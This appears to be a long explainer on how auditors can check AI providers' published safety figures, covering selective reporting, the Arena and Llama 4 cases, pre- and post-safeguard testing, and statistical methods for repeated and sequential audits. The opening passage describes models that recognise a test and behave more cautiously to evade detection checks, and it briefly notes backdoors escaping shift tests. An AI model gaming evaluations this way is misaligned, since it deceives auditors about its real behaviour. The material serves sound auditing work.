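The test misses most models that are cautious throughout because their answers look like those of an ordinary, safer model. This is a serious gap for an auditor, since a model that recognises the whole test may well behave better on all of it. A second check compares the model's ability on 40 requests with an earlier estimate. It flagged 84% of the models that were always cautious, and the two checks together flagged 94% to 97% of the runs of each type. However, the earlier estimate must come from a time when the model was behaving normally, and a new model has no such history. Either check can also make a false accusation, so using both gives a false accusation rate of at least 10%.

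Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the 10% as a policy choice about how many genuine models an auditor would needlessly re-examine. That rate is reasonable for deciding where to look more closely, but far too high for publicly finding that a provider's claim is false. They tested only models that followed a written instruction to be cautious. A model trained to evade detection might vary its answers more plausibly.

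### Findings created by the auditor's own software

Suppose a setting in the auditor's software cuts off long answers, and 12 of the 1,000 answers arrive incomplete. If the software counts every answer it can't read as harmful, the number of harmful answers would rise from the invented provider's 10 to 22, and the final report would show only that total.

*Auditing the Audit* (Li, Fan and Zhuang) reports several failures of this kind. In one case, software that extracted answers from free text could read only 44% of them and marked the rest as wrong. In another, a model scored 99% for fairness because the software treated the stereotyped sentence in each pair as the correct answer, so the score meant that the model nearly always preferred the stereotype. A third test always listed the correct options first, and one model got a perfect score on it.

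Li and colleagues also changed the format of questions to see whether the models' answers would change. For two of the benchmarks, one type of change never reached the models because the team had corrected one file and overlooked another. An auditor would have concluded from the results that the format didn't affect the models. The team introduced another error while fixing an earlier one, and found it only by looking at the raw scores for individual cases.

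The team's six-point checklist covers whether changes reach the model, whether the model does better than guessing, whether the measured effects are large enough to compare, whether the uncertainty calculation keeps matched answers together, whether the benchmark rewards changing the answer or keeping it the same, and whether each repair has its own test. No result could have passed all six checks, because the team had not fully implemented the last two. The lack of confirmatory results is therefore not evidence that the benchmarks are bad, though the errors were real.

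Li and colleagues want auditors to publish a log of every error they found, with its date, the results it affected, the correction, and the figures before and after. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* adds a way to limit changes made after the fact. Its researchers wrote down each analysis and its decision rule before running it, kept the predictions that failed, and set up their programs to stop instead of overwriting an existing result.

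An auditor can also try the software on models whose behaviour is already known. Gautam and colleagues ran their test on ordinary models and on copies altered to stop refusing requests. With the more reliable graders and simulated users, a randomly chosen run of the ordinary model scored safer than a run of the altered copy at least 89% of the time. If the auditor's software can't distinguish such a pair, the auditor should fix it before using it to judge the difference between 10 harmful answers and 22.

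## Finding results that were not reported

A provider can mislead readers without publishing a single wrong number. Suppose the invented provider's model really gives harmful answers to 2% of harmful requests. The provider could still truthfully publish a figure close to 1% by leaving out one of four things:

- A whole test. Say the 1,000 requests cover ten subjects, with 100 requests each. Nine subjects draw one harmful answer each and hacking draws 11, which makes 20 in 1,000. A provider that calls the hacking requests a separate test and doesn't publish it can report 9 in 900, or 1%.
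- Unfavourable runs of a test. The provider sends 1,000 requests several times over and publishes the run with the fewest harmful answers.
- Other checkpoints. The provider tests several versions of the model and publishes the best result, even if it releases a different version or the best one was partly lucky.
- Results before or after safeguards. The model gives harmful answers 2% of the time on its own, filters stop half of them, and the provider publishes only the 1% it measured with filters on. Anyone who gets round the filters faces the unpublished rate.

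In each case, an auditor who compares the published figure with the transcripts behind it will find it correct. Tamper-evident records don't help if they cover only the run the provider chose to show.

### The best of ten runs

At a true rate of 2%, a run of 1,000 requests gives 20 harmful answers on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.4. If F(c) is the chance that one run gives c or fewer, the chance that the best of k independent runs does so is

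1 − (1 − F(c))ᵏ.

| Runs made | Average of the lowest count | Chance that the lowest count is 10 or fewer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 | 1% |
| 5 | 15 | 5% |
| 10 | 13.5 | 10% |
| 50 | 10.8 | 40% |

With ten runs, the provider can usually report about 13 or 14 harmful answers. The table assumes that every run uses new requests. Results vary less when the same requests are repeated, because some nearly always get a harmful answer and others never do. If the 20 harmful answers come from 40 requests that each get a harmful answer half the time, the best of ten runs averages about 15.

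Reporting only the best of several runs works even better when the result is a pass or a fail. A model with a 10% chance of passing a test has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of passing at least once in ten runs, and the provider can then announce that it passed.

The auditor needs the number of attempts because the same published figure can be fairly good evidence or almost none. Suppose the provider publishes a result of 13 harmful answers in 1,000. A model with a true rate of 2% would give 13 or fewer in only 6% of single runs, so if the provider made one run, the true rate is probably below 2%. If the provider made ten runs and published the best, the figure means very little, because a model with a 2% rate would produce at least one result that low about 49% of the time. For that model, all ten results together would be much more informative, showing about 200 harmful answers in 10,000, which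 puts the rate between roughly 1.7% and 2.3%.

A single re-run rarely reveals selective reporting. If the auditor gets a typical 20 and the provider published 13, the two-proportion test gives a z of only about 1.2, and chance alone produces a gap that large about 11% of the time.

Re-running many published tests works better. Suppose the auditor repeats 20 tests from the same system card with fresh requests. If the provider ran each test once, the auditor's result should be worse than the published one about half the time, ignoring ties. If the provider published the best of ten runs, the auditor's result should be worse ten times in 11, since each of the 11 runs is equally likely to be the best. For a provider that ran each test once, the chance that 17 or more of the 20 results are worse is about 0.1%. A stricter grader could also make most of the results worse, so the auditor should check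 for that and then ask for the run records.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of unreported results comes from a popularity ranking rather than a safety test. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where users send a request to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. LMArena, which runs the site, turns the votes into scores, which AI companies advertise.

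*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. The researchers also collected about 5,800 contests between January and March 2025 to look for unreleased models under code names. They counted 27 from Meta in the weeks leading up to its Llama 4 release, and ten from Google. A provider could learn each variant's score privately and publish only the score of the one it released.

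To measure how much luck could add to a score, the team entered two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the organisers. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. The researchers disclose that many of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

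LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlap, so the difference between their scores is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a provider that publishes the higher score takes advantage of this noise. The 95% margin is about 21 points either way, so the standard error is about 11 points. On average, the better of two identical copies then scores 6 points too high, and the best of 27 scores about 21 points too high.

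LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The two estimates are compatible if Cohere's copies had fewer votes, because the error shrinks as votes accumulate. Singh and colleagues' simulation is weaker evidence than their experiment. In one place they report a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants, and in another a gain of about 100 points from testing ten. The size of the gain depends on how much the simulated variants differ.

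LMArena also argues, in a technical note called *Feedback on Figure 7*, that choosing a variant that really is better is not a bias, because helping providers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. This is fair if the provider releases that variant, but the winning score will still be too good. Suppose ten checkpoints have true harmful-answer rates that average 2%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, or 3 answers per 1,000 requests. If each checkpoint is tested on 1,000 requests, the variance in harmful answers is 3² = 9 from real differences and about 19.6 from chance. The winner will show about 12 harmful answers, 8 fewer than average, but only 9/(9 + 19.6), or 31%, of that advantage is real. Its true rate is therefore about 1.7%, not the measured 1.2%. The provider was right to choose this checkpoint, but should test it again on new requests before publishing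 a figure.

The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories and concluded that only some providers knew they could test several. LMArena replies that it published its policy in March 2024, that any provider may submit variants, and that large companies submit more because they develop more. It also says it tested nine pre-release models for Cohere.

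Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under its April 2026 policy, if a model collected votes before its release, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. Once Arena starts testing a public model, it won't stop the test or withhold the score. But providers may still try several unreleased variants and receive their scores privately. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently and suggested a limit of three private variants at a time. The new votes keep a lucky pre-release result from inflating the published score, but readers still can't see how many variants a provider tried.

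### The Llama 4 entry

In its Llama 4 announcement, reproduced in Willison's *Llama 4*, Meta reported an Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of its Maverick model. That version ranked second. When the organisers added Meta's public version, it ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The 30-place gap overstates the difference in quality because many models have nearly equal scores.

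Meta's sentence was true, and the entry's name included the word "Experimental". *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, from heise online, points out that the organisers' rules didn't specifically forbid customised versions. But Meta didn't say with the entry that the result didn't apply to the freely available model.

In more than 2,000 contests that LMArena released, the experimental version gave longer answers with more formatting and many emoticons. LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that this version was customised to please human voters. A Meta spokesperson answered that "we experiment with all types of custom variants", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Meta's head of generative AI denied a separate accusation that the company had trained the models on test questions. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that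 "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

Arena now requires the provider of a model that appears there shortly before its general release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard. In Llama 4's case, outsiders could discover the difference because Meta had published the released version's weights. For a hosted model, an auditor would need answers saved during the test and an identity test to compare them with the model's current answers.

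### How model reports score on STREAM

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a 28-item checklist for reporting tests of a model's chemical and biological capabilities. Several items would make selective reporting harder. A report should name the exact model version and the active safeguards, state how many times the company ran the test, and give results under other conditions. It should also say what result would have overturned the company's conclusion, and whether the company registered this beforehand.

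*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applied the checklist to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two researchers judged each item separately, the team then settled disagreements, and the companies could comment. All three researchers had worked on STREAM, so a check by outsiders would be useful.

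OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable items for one test, but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's met 11 of 23 for its best-reported test, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19. Together, the three reports at least partly met 16 of the 23 items, eight of them fully. None met the other seven, which include giving an example question, describing the elicitation in full and stating what would have overturned the conclusion. Without that last item, a reader can't tell whether a company set its standard before or after it saw the scores.

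The choice of test version can hide a change between models. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one answer per question. SecureBio, which created the test, later used a harder version in which the model has to find all the correct answers, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Readers of OpenAI's report would have missed this improvement, though OpenAI was not concealing it, since SecureBio published its recommended method only after the report came out.

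The three reports date from spring 2025, before STREAM existed, so the scores don't show whether companies have since adopted it. STREAM also assesses only the tests a company chose to report, so a company could score well on every item and still leave out the test with the most worrying result.

### Results before and after safeguards

A model can do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge because it lacks the knowledge or because it refuses to answer. Suppose a model can answer 60% of the questions in a biology test but refuses 90% of them when its safeguards are on, so that it scores 6%. A reader who sees only the 6% might conclude that the model knows little about the subject, and that mistake would be serious if someone jailbreaks the model or steals its weights. If the provider publishes only the 60%, readers can't tell whether the safeguards work.

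Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that deciding whether to release a model requires both results. The table summarizes their four cases.

| Without safeguards | With safeguards, the model refuses reliably | With safeguards, the model often complies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No dangerous capability found | Probably safe to host or to release with open weights | Possibly safe now, but a more capable successor needs better safeguards |
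| Dangerous capability found | Possibly safe to host with restrictions, if the company protects the weights | Not safe to deploy until the safeguards improve |

Both tests can underestimate the danger, because testers may fail to bring out everything a model can do and attackers keep finding new jailbreaks.

In their review of company practice, written in early 2025, Bowen and colleagues found that OpenAI's report on o1 included detailed results both with and without safeguards. Google tested Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards. Anthropic used a "low-refusal" version of Claude 3 and 3.5 but did not say how often it still refused requests. Meta described some cyber tests of Llama 3.1 as "without guardrails", although the models still refused some requests.

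The last two cases show how a provider could meet a requirement to report both results and still mislead. It could call a partly safeguarded model unprotected, which would make the model's dangerous capabilities look smaller. An auditor should ask how often the supposedly unprotected model refuses, and check that it does at least as well as the ordinary model on harmless tasks. If it does worse, the provider may have damaged the model while removing its safeguards.

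There are practical objections to reporting both. Companies often train a model to be safe and useful at the same time, so an unprotected version may not exist unless someone builds one. Publishing its scores could also show attackers which models are worth breaking into. Bowen and colleagues would let companies give the full results to government bodies and tell the public only whether the model crossed a stated threshold. This keeps hazardous details private, but readers can't tell whether a model is just below the threshold or far below it.

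### Plans, logs and custody

To find other kinds of omission, an auditor needs evidence from before or during testing. The table compares three ways of getting this evidence with the reporting methods described above and below.

| Remedy | Whole tests | Unfavourable runs | Other checkpoints | Before or after safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plan registered before the run | Yes, if the plan lists every test | Only if it fixes the number of runs | Only if it names the checkpoints | Only if it lists both conditions |
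| Log of every run | Yes, if it covers every test | Yes | Yes | Yes, if both were run |
| Test set held by an outsider | No | Yes, for that test set | Yes, for that test set | Only if the outsider requires both |
| Reporting with and without safeguards | No | No | No | Yes |
| Audit card | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Evaluation Cards | Partly | No | No | No |

A registered plan helps because many choices can affect a result. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which covers experiments on how much AI helps people with a task, warns about hidden choices of model settings, prompts, data preparation and analysis. A provider that makes these choices after seeing the results can pick the combination that looks best. If it registers them first, the auditor can compare the plan with the system card line by line.

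The easiest way to evade registration is to run the test first and register the plan afterwards. A provider could also write a plan so vague that any result fits it, or register ten plans and report only the one that gave the result it wanted. Sealing the plans to protect secrets makes this selective reporting easier, because outsiders see only hashes. The registry should number each provider's plans and require the provider to show the auditor all of them, including abandoned ones, by a fixed date.

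Evaluators may need to experiment with prompts and tools before they know how to test a model properly, so a rigid plan could make the test weaker. They can experiment freely, record that work as exploratory, and register the plan for the final run once they have settled on a method. This adds little time to a test with 1,000 short requests, but it could delay a release if the final run takes weeks.

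A run log has to include unfinished runs. Suppose a full run has 1,000 requests, and the provider abandons any run in which the first 200 produce three or more harmful answers. If the true rate is 2%, the provider will abandon about three quarters of its runs, and the ones it finishes will average about 17.5 harmful answers instead of 20. A log of completed runs alone would make this look like honest testing. Some runs fail for legitimate reasons, such as software crashes, so the provider should record why it discarded each run, preferably before anyone sees the score.

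A provider could also keep bad runs out of the log by calling them debugging or by using computers that the logging software doesn't cover. The auditor can look for these runs by comparing the log with computing records and interviewing the staff who ran the tests. The log is easy to keep, but explaining it may take a lot of work, because a provider can test hundreds of checkpoints during training. A bad result for an early checkpoint isn't evidence against the final one. The provider could show the auditor the whole log and publish a short statement, for example that it completed three runs on the released checkpoint, with 12, 19 and 23 harmful answers, and abandoned one because of a server failure.

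If an outsider holds the test questions, the provider can't run the test in secret, and the outsider can count the attempts. But the outsider might still not report them all. The Arena organisers knew about every private variant, yet their policy was to publish results only for publicly available models. An agreement that gives an outsider custody of the questions should therefore require the outsider to disclose the number of attempts and all the scores, at least to the auditor.

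Even when an outside party holds the test questions, a provider can practise on similar ones or save the questions when they reach its servers. Singh and colleagues tested how much such data could help by training models with different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% of the training mix increased the models' win rate on a related benchmark from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objects that this benchmark has 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as judge, so the gain on the Arena could differ. The experiment is still a good reason to use new questions for each official run, or to run the test inside secure hardware.

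Custody is also the most intrusive of the three methods. The company has to let an outsider test an unreleased model, and someone has to pay for it. For tests about weapons, the outsider must keep dangerous questions secure. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that where publishing details would be hazardous, a company can give them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in its report. The statement should cover the number of runs as well as the content of the test, because otherwise the company could still have picked its best run.

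### Audit cards and Evaluation Cards

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard summary of how an evaluation was done. It covers who the evaluators were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. The section on access should state whether the safeguards were on, which would expose some one-sided results.

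Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025 from 0 to 2. The reports averaged 1.15 for describing their procedures, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for how the evaluators were chosen and paid. The scores measure openness rather than quality, so an evaluator who states and justifies that nobody reviewed the work gets full marks for that item.

A provider can fill in an audit card truthfully without mentioning nine unpublished runs, because the card describes the evaluation the provider chose to report. Auditors could fix this by adding a line to the card for the total number of runs. Staufer and colleagues suggest redacting confidential details, which at least lets readers see where something is missing.

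*Evaluation Cards* gathers published results automatically, so companies don't have to fill in another form. Its database covers about 100,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. If the database has scores on a safety benchmark for most comparable models but not for the provider's model, the auditor should ask whether the provider ran that benchmark.

Few results can be compared so far, because only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the database's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Some of these differences probably come from unreported settings rather than selective reporting. The database does not include private results, and the project leaves it to registration systems to record commitments made before a run.

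An auditor can make a similar comparison by hand, using the provider's previous system card and those of its competitors. If a test in the previous card is missing from the new one, it is worth asking why. The reason may be innocent, since companies drop old tests when nearly every model gets a perfect score.

The auditor should put these questions in writing and ask for a signed answer that lists every test the provider ran on the released model, including every attempt at each test, the checkpoint and safeguards used in each attempt, and every result the provider left out. If the provider answers, it has to either disclose a bad run or lie about it, whereas it could leave the run out of a system card without stating anything false.

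## Correcting for repeated testing

A provider that retries a test until it passes gets a misleadingly good result, and an auditor who keeps testing until the provider fails gets a misleadingly bad one. A 5% limit on false accusations covers a single test whose result the auditor reads once. Auditors and regulators go beyond that in several ways:

- An auditor may look at the count while an audit is still running. Suppose the auditor plans 1,000 requests, checks after every 200, and stops as soon as the count would be significant at the 5% level in a test of that size. If the true rate is 1%, about 8% of such audits end in a false accusation, compared with 4.8% for one look at the end. Zhou and colleagues note that an auditor who goes on checking the p-value forever is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually.
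- An auditor may test the same service every week. With 52 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of accusing an honest provider at least once in the year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%.
- A regulator may test many providers, or many kinds of harm, at once. Valentin (2026), in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, calculates that ten independent tests at the 5% level produce at least one false rejection about 40% of the time. The figure is somewhat lower if the tests share data.

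### Many harms or many providers

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% limit by the number of tests, so each of ten tests has a limit of 0.5%. This keeps the family-wise error rate, the probability of making at least one false accusation, at or below 5%, whether or not the tests are independent.

Holm's procedure gives the same protection and is never less sensitive. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 5%/10, the next with 5%/9, then 5%/8 and so on. The auditor stops at the first p-value that exceeds its limit.

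The false-discovery rate is the average share of accusations that are false. To keep it at or below 5% when testing ten claims, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure compares the smallest p-value with 0.5%, the next with 1%, then 1.5% and so on. It finds the largest p-value that meets its limit and rejects that claim and all those with smaller p-values. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for many kinds of positively related ones.

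Suppose a provider claims that at most 1% of answers are harmful in each of ten subjects, and the auditor sends 1,000 requests on each. The table shows the six highest counts of harmful answers. The other four subjects had between 7 and 11 each.

| Harmful answers | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 23 | 0.03% | 0.5% | 0.50% | 0.5% |
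| 21 | 0.15% | 0.5% | 0.56% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 0.33% | 0.5% | 0.63% | 1.5% |
| 19 | 0.69% | 0.5% | 0.71% | 2.0% |
| 18 | 1.4% | 0.5% | 0.83% | 2.5% |
| 16 | 4.8% | 0.5% | 1.00% | 3.0% |
| Claims judged false | 6 if uncorrected | 3 | 4 | 5 |

A regulator should control the family-wise error rate when each finding leads directly to a fine or a public accusation. The false-discovery rate is better suited to screening, where a finding leads only to a closer look and a few false findings are tolerable.

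The difference in detection grows with the number of tests. Suppose a regulator tests 200 providers that all claim a harmful-answer rate of 1%, but 40 of them actually have a rate of 2%. Without a correction, the regulator catches about 34 of the 40 and falsely accuses about eight honest providers. Bonferroni raises the cut-off from 16 to 24 harmful answers, so the regulator makes almost no false accusations but catches only about eight of the 40. Benjamini–Hochberg usually gives a cut-off of about 20, at which the regulator catches about 21 of the 40 and falsely accuses fewer than one provider on average.

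In this example, the regulator can do better than any of these by testing again. If it sends 1,000 new requests to each of the 42 or so providers that fail the uncorrected test, and accuses only those that fail twice, it catches about 29 of the 40. An honest provider fails both tests only 0.2% of the time. The second round increases the number of requests by about a fifth.

### Planned looks at a running audit

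An auditor who wants to stop early can fix the number of looks in advance and use a stricter limit at each one. Statisticians call this a group-sequential test, and clinical trials have used such tests since the 1970s. After 200, 400, 600, 800 and 1,000 requests, for example, the auditor could judge the claim false if the total number of harmful answers had reached at least 6, 10, 12, 15 and 17, respectively. A model with a true rate of 1% has just under a 5% chance of reaching at least one of these limits.

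If the true rate is 3%, the auditor almost always detects the difference and needs only about 340 requests on average. The auditor is slightly less likely to detect a smaller difference than with a single test of 1,000 requests. At a true rate of 2%, the final cut-off of 17 guarantees a detection rate of at least 78%, compared with 85% for the single test.

The auditor has to follow the plan, however. If the count is 16 after the last look, the auditor can't send another 500 requests and test again, because the planned limits have already used up the 5%.

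### E-values and betting

E-values let an auditor check the results repeatedly without planning the checks in advance. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 when the hypothesis under test is true. Suppose the auditor starts with $1 and bets against the provider's claim at odds that are fair if the claim is true. The e-value is the amount of money the auditor then has, and a larger amount is stronger evidence that the claim is false.

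Suppose the claimed rate is at most 1% and the auditor bets that it is 3%. A harmful answer is three times as probable at 3% as at 1%, so it triples the auditor's money. A harmless answer is slightly less probable, so it multiplies the money by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98. If the true rate is 1%, the average multiplier is

0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × (0.97/0.99) = 1,

and if the true rate is lower, the average is below 1. After n answers, of which h are harmful, the e-value is

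E = 3ʰ × (0.97/0.99)ⁿ⁻ʰ.

The auditor can multiply the results of successive audits, as long as each one uses new requests. In this example, the auditor sends 200 requests a week.

| Week | Harmful answers | E-value for the week | Running product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.48 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 6 | 13.9 | 30.6 |

The auditor judges the claim false when the product reaches 20, which happens in the third week. This rule limits false accusations to 5%. Suppose the auditor always stops on reaching $20. If the claim is true, no bet is better than fair, so the average amount at the end is at most $1. If more than 5% of audits of true claims reached $20, that average would have to exceed 0.05 × $20 = $1, which is impossible. This result, called Ville's inequality, holds however often the auditor looks and whatever the reason for stopping. A year of weekly audits therefore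 has at most a 5% chance of ending in a false accusation, instead of 93%.

If the true rate is 3%, the product reaches 20 after 230 to 310 requests on average. But a test that lets the auditor stop at any time requires more harmful answers to judge the claim false than one that doesn't. The table shows the number needed under each method.

| Requests so far | One test, at this size only | Five planned looks | E-value, at any time |
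| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| 400 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 600 | 11 | 12 | 14 |
| 800 | 14 | 15 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 17 | 21 |

The choice of bet also affects whether the audit detects a false claim. If the true rate is above 1% but below about 1.8%, the claim is false, but an auditor who bets on 3% will typically lose money over a long audit and may never detect the falsehood. Zhou and colleagues instead base each bet on the failure rate estimated from earlier answers. The odds stay fair because the auditor places each bet before seeing the answer.

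Brannath and Fischer (2026), in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs*, show that e-values are formally equivalent to the flexible designs that clinical researchers developed separately. Clinical researchers usually try to use up the whole 5% allowance for false positives, which makes detection more likely, while users of e-values usually leave part of it unused so that someone can continue testing later. If one audit ends with an e-value of 8, another auditor can continue it with new requests and needs to multiply that value by only 2.5 to reach the threshold of 20.

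*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) compared a betting test to a test with a fixed number of queries for detecting a provider that diverts 30% of requests to another model. The betting test needed about 28 queries on average when the substitute was a different size of the same model and about 68 when it was an unrelated model, both comparable to the fixed-number test. When only the temperature differed, the betting test almost never reached a verdict within 200 queries. *SLICE* (2026) also uses e-values to audit this kind of diversion. Both papers simulated the diversion with real answers, so results on live services could differ.

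An auditor can also test several harms at once by averaging their e-values, as Hartog and Lei (2026) describe in *Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values*. Suppose the e-values for two harms are 30 and 12. Bonferroni would require an e-value of at least 40 for either harm, so the auditor could reject neither claim. With averaging, the auditor can reject the claim about the first harm because its e-value (30) and the average of the two (21) are both at least 20. Hartog and Lei warn that ordinary p-values can be much more powerful when the sample size is fixed and the auditor needs none of this flexibility.

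*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes software that uses a Bayesian method to end an evaluation once the estimate is precise enough. The estimate doesn't depend on the stopping rule, but the method doesn't guarantee that at most 5% of honest providers will be accused. It can also fail if the model changes during the evaluation or if earlier answers determine the next questions.

### Monitoring a service for months

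In long-term monitoring, the running product can be slow to detect a rise in the rate, because the auditor must first recover earlier losses. After ten weeks at a true rate of 1%, with 200 requests a week, the auditor's dollar will typically have shrunk to about a millionth of a cent. If the rate then rises to 3%, the auditor needs about eight weeks to reach $20. An auditor who started betting when the rate rose would need little more than one week.

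Zhou and colleagues describe a remedy that splits the starting money among all possible starting times. If the auditor sets aside 1/52 of a dollar for each week of the year, the share that starts in week 11 has to grow 1,040-fold instead of 20-fold. That takes about three weeks, and the chance of a false accusation over the whole year is still at most 5%.

*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a betting test that a regulator can use to check whether a model it certified has changed its behaviour. The regulator sends each prompt to both the certified version and the current one, and a program scores the answers, for example for toxicity. A small neural network, trained on the earlier scores, then bets on how the two versions' next scores will differ. The regulator can set a tolerance for small changes, which reduces the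 winnings from each bet.

Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three open models by fine-tuning them. Even among the least changed versions of Llama 3, the test detected almost 80% within 2,000 prompts. False alarms stayed below 5% for all three models. The test isn't designed to find isolated changes such as backdoors, which alter the model's behaviour only after a rare trigger. The regulator also needs continued access to the certified version, which a provider may want to shut down.

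Monitoring can cost less when a service returns the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints from ten providers and compared the latest 24 sets of probabilities with the previous 24. They estimate that this costs 14 cents per endpoint a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' identity test. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, which gives access to many providers' models, returned the probabilities.

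The study covered almost 43 endpoint-years, or about 375,000 hourly checks. A 5% limit on each check's false-alarm rate would have allowed nearly 19,000 false alarms. Chauvin and colleagues instead raised an alarm only when the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and large in absolute terms. This rule of thumb has no proven error rate. It produced 37 alarms, but no provider confirmed what had happened. Two declined to give details, one of them adding that it makes changes regularly, and two others didn't reply.

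Such an alarm is a reason to repeat the safety test, but it does not show that the provider did anything wrong. In laboratory experiments, the method detected a single step of fine-tuning, which might not affect the rate of harmful answers.

### Choosing the next request from earlier answers

An auditor who finds two harmful answers about poisons will want to ask more about poisons. Doing so would bias an ordinary test, but Zhou and colleagues' adaptive audit allows it because it tests a minimum standard for every common type of request rather than an overall rate. The auditor may bet at any time against any type that makes up at least 5% of requests.

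In their automated version, the auditor trains a small neural network on the answers graded so far to predict which types of request the model will handle badly. If the predicted score for some type is below the standard, the auditor draws the next request from that type. Otherwise the auditor explores types whose predicted scores are low or uncertain. After each answer, the auditor updates the e-value and retrains the network.

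Zhou and colleagues first tried this on 448 difficult science questions, with simulated failures concentrated in chemistry and a required accuracy of 85%. They then audited real software that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The software agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but agreement fell below the required 83% in 11 of the 28 categories. The auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without being told which they were.

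The adaptive methods found failures more often than fixed sampling plans, and with fewer graded answers. Some audits reached a conclusion after as few as 20 answers. An auditor who already knew the location of the simulated weakness needed about 15 to 25, so much of the grading goes toward finding the weakness. When the model had no weak area, the better adaptive auditors needed substantially more answers to pass it than the fixed plans did. The fixed plans were quicker partly because they were worse at finding failures, and they often passed faulty models too.

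The audit also can't pass a model until the auditor has made a minimum number of requests, which the auditor sets in advance (40 in the main experiments). Zhou and colleagues prove that no test could reliably pass a model sooner, because the auditor's search might still succeed later.

The 5% limit on false accusations applies to the hypothesis the auditor tested, which may not be the provider's claim. Suppose 5% of the invented provider's requests concern poisons, and its model gives harmful answers to 20% of those and to none of the others. The overall rate is 1%, as claimed. An adaptive auditor who bets on a 20% rate for poisons could reject the 1% standard after two harmful answers in 16 requests about poisons. This would be an important discovery about the model, but it wouldn't show that the provider's figure was false.

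The guarantee also assumes that the auditor samples each type of request as often as it occurs in use. An auditor who writes the requests may find a failure on a type that makes up much less than 5% of use.

### When more data makes the error worse

Correcting for repeated testing cannot fix an audit that tests the wrong hypothesis. Lu and colleagues showed that larger audits can make false accusations more common when the auditor compares a service with the wrong configuration, and e-values have the same problem. The grader described earlier wrongly flags 1.2% of harmless answers, so a true rate of 1% becomes a measured rate of about 2.2%. With that grader, the bet on 3% will reach $20 after roughly 700 to 1,000 requests on average, even though the claim is true, and an auditor who monitors the service for long enough will almost certainly accuse an honest provider.

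The test fails faster when requests are similar. If the auditor sends each request in five wordings and the model treats them alike, one weakness produces five harmful answers in a row. Those five answers multiply the auditor's money by 3⁵ = 243, which is enough to judge the claim false at once. The auditor should send only one wording of each request, or count the answers to all five wordings as one.

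A provider may also have good reasons to change the service between two looks. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists fine-tuning, quantization, new system prompts and further reinforcement learning among the possible changes. The auditor then has to decide which hypothesis the running product tests. If the hypothesis is that the rate stayed at or below 1% throughout the year, the auditor can keep multiplying across versions. Reaching 20 then shows that the rate was above 1% at some point, but the current version may be fine. To judge the current version, the auditor has to start again at $1 when that version appears.

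If the auditor restarts the test after each model update, a provider can escape detection by updating the model whenever evidence starts to accumulate. The auditor can prevent this by keeping two products, one for the current version and one for the provider's continuing claim. The second needs its own share of the 5%.

### When a finding should lapse

If the hosted model gave 22 harmful answers to 1,000 requests on 3 March, that result stays true of that day but gradually becomes weaker evidence about the answers users get. The audit report should therefore give the date of the test and the date after which readers should stop relying on the result.

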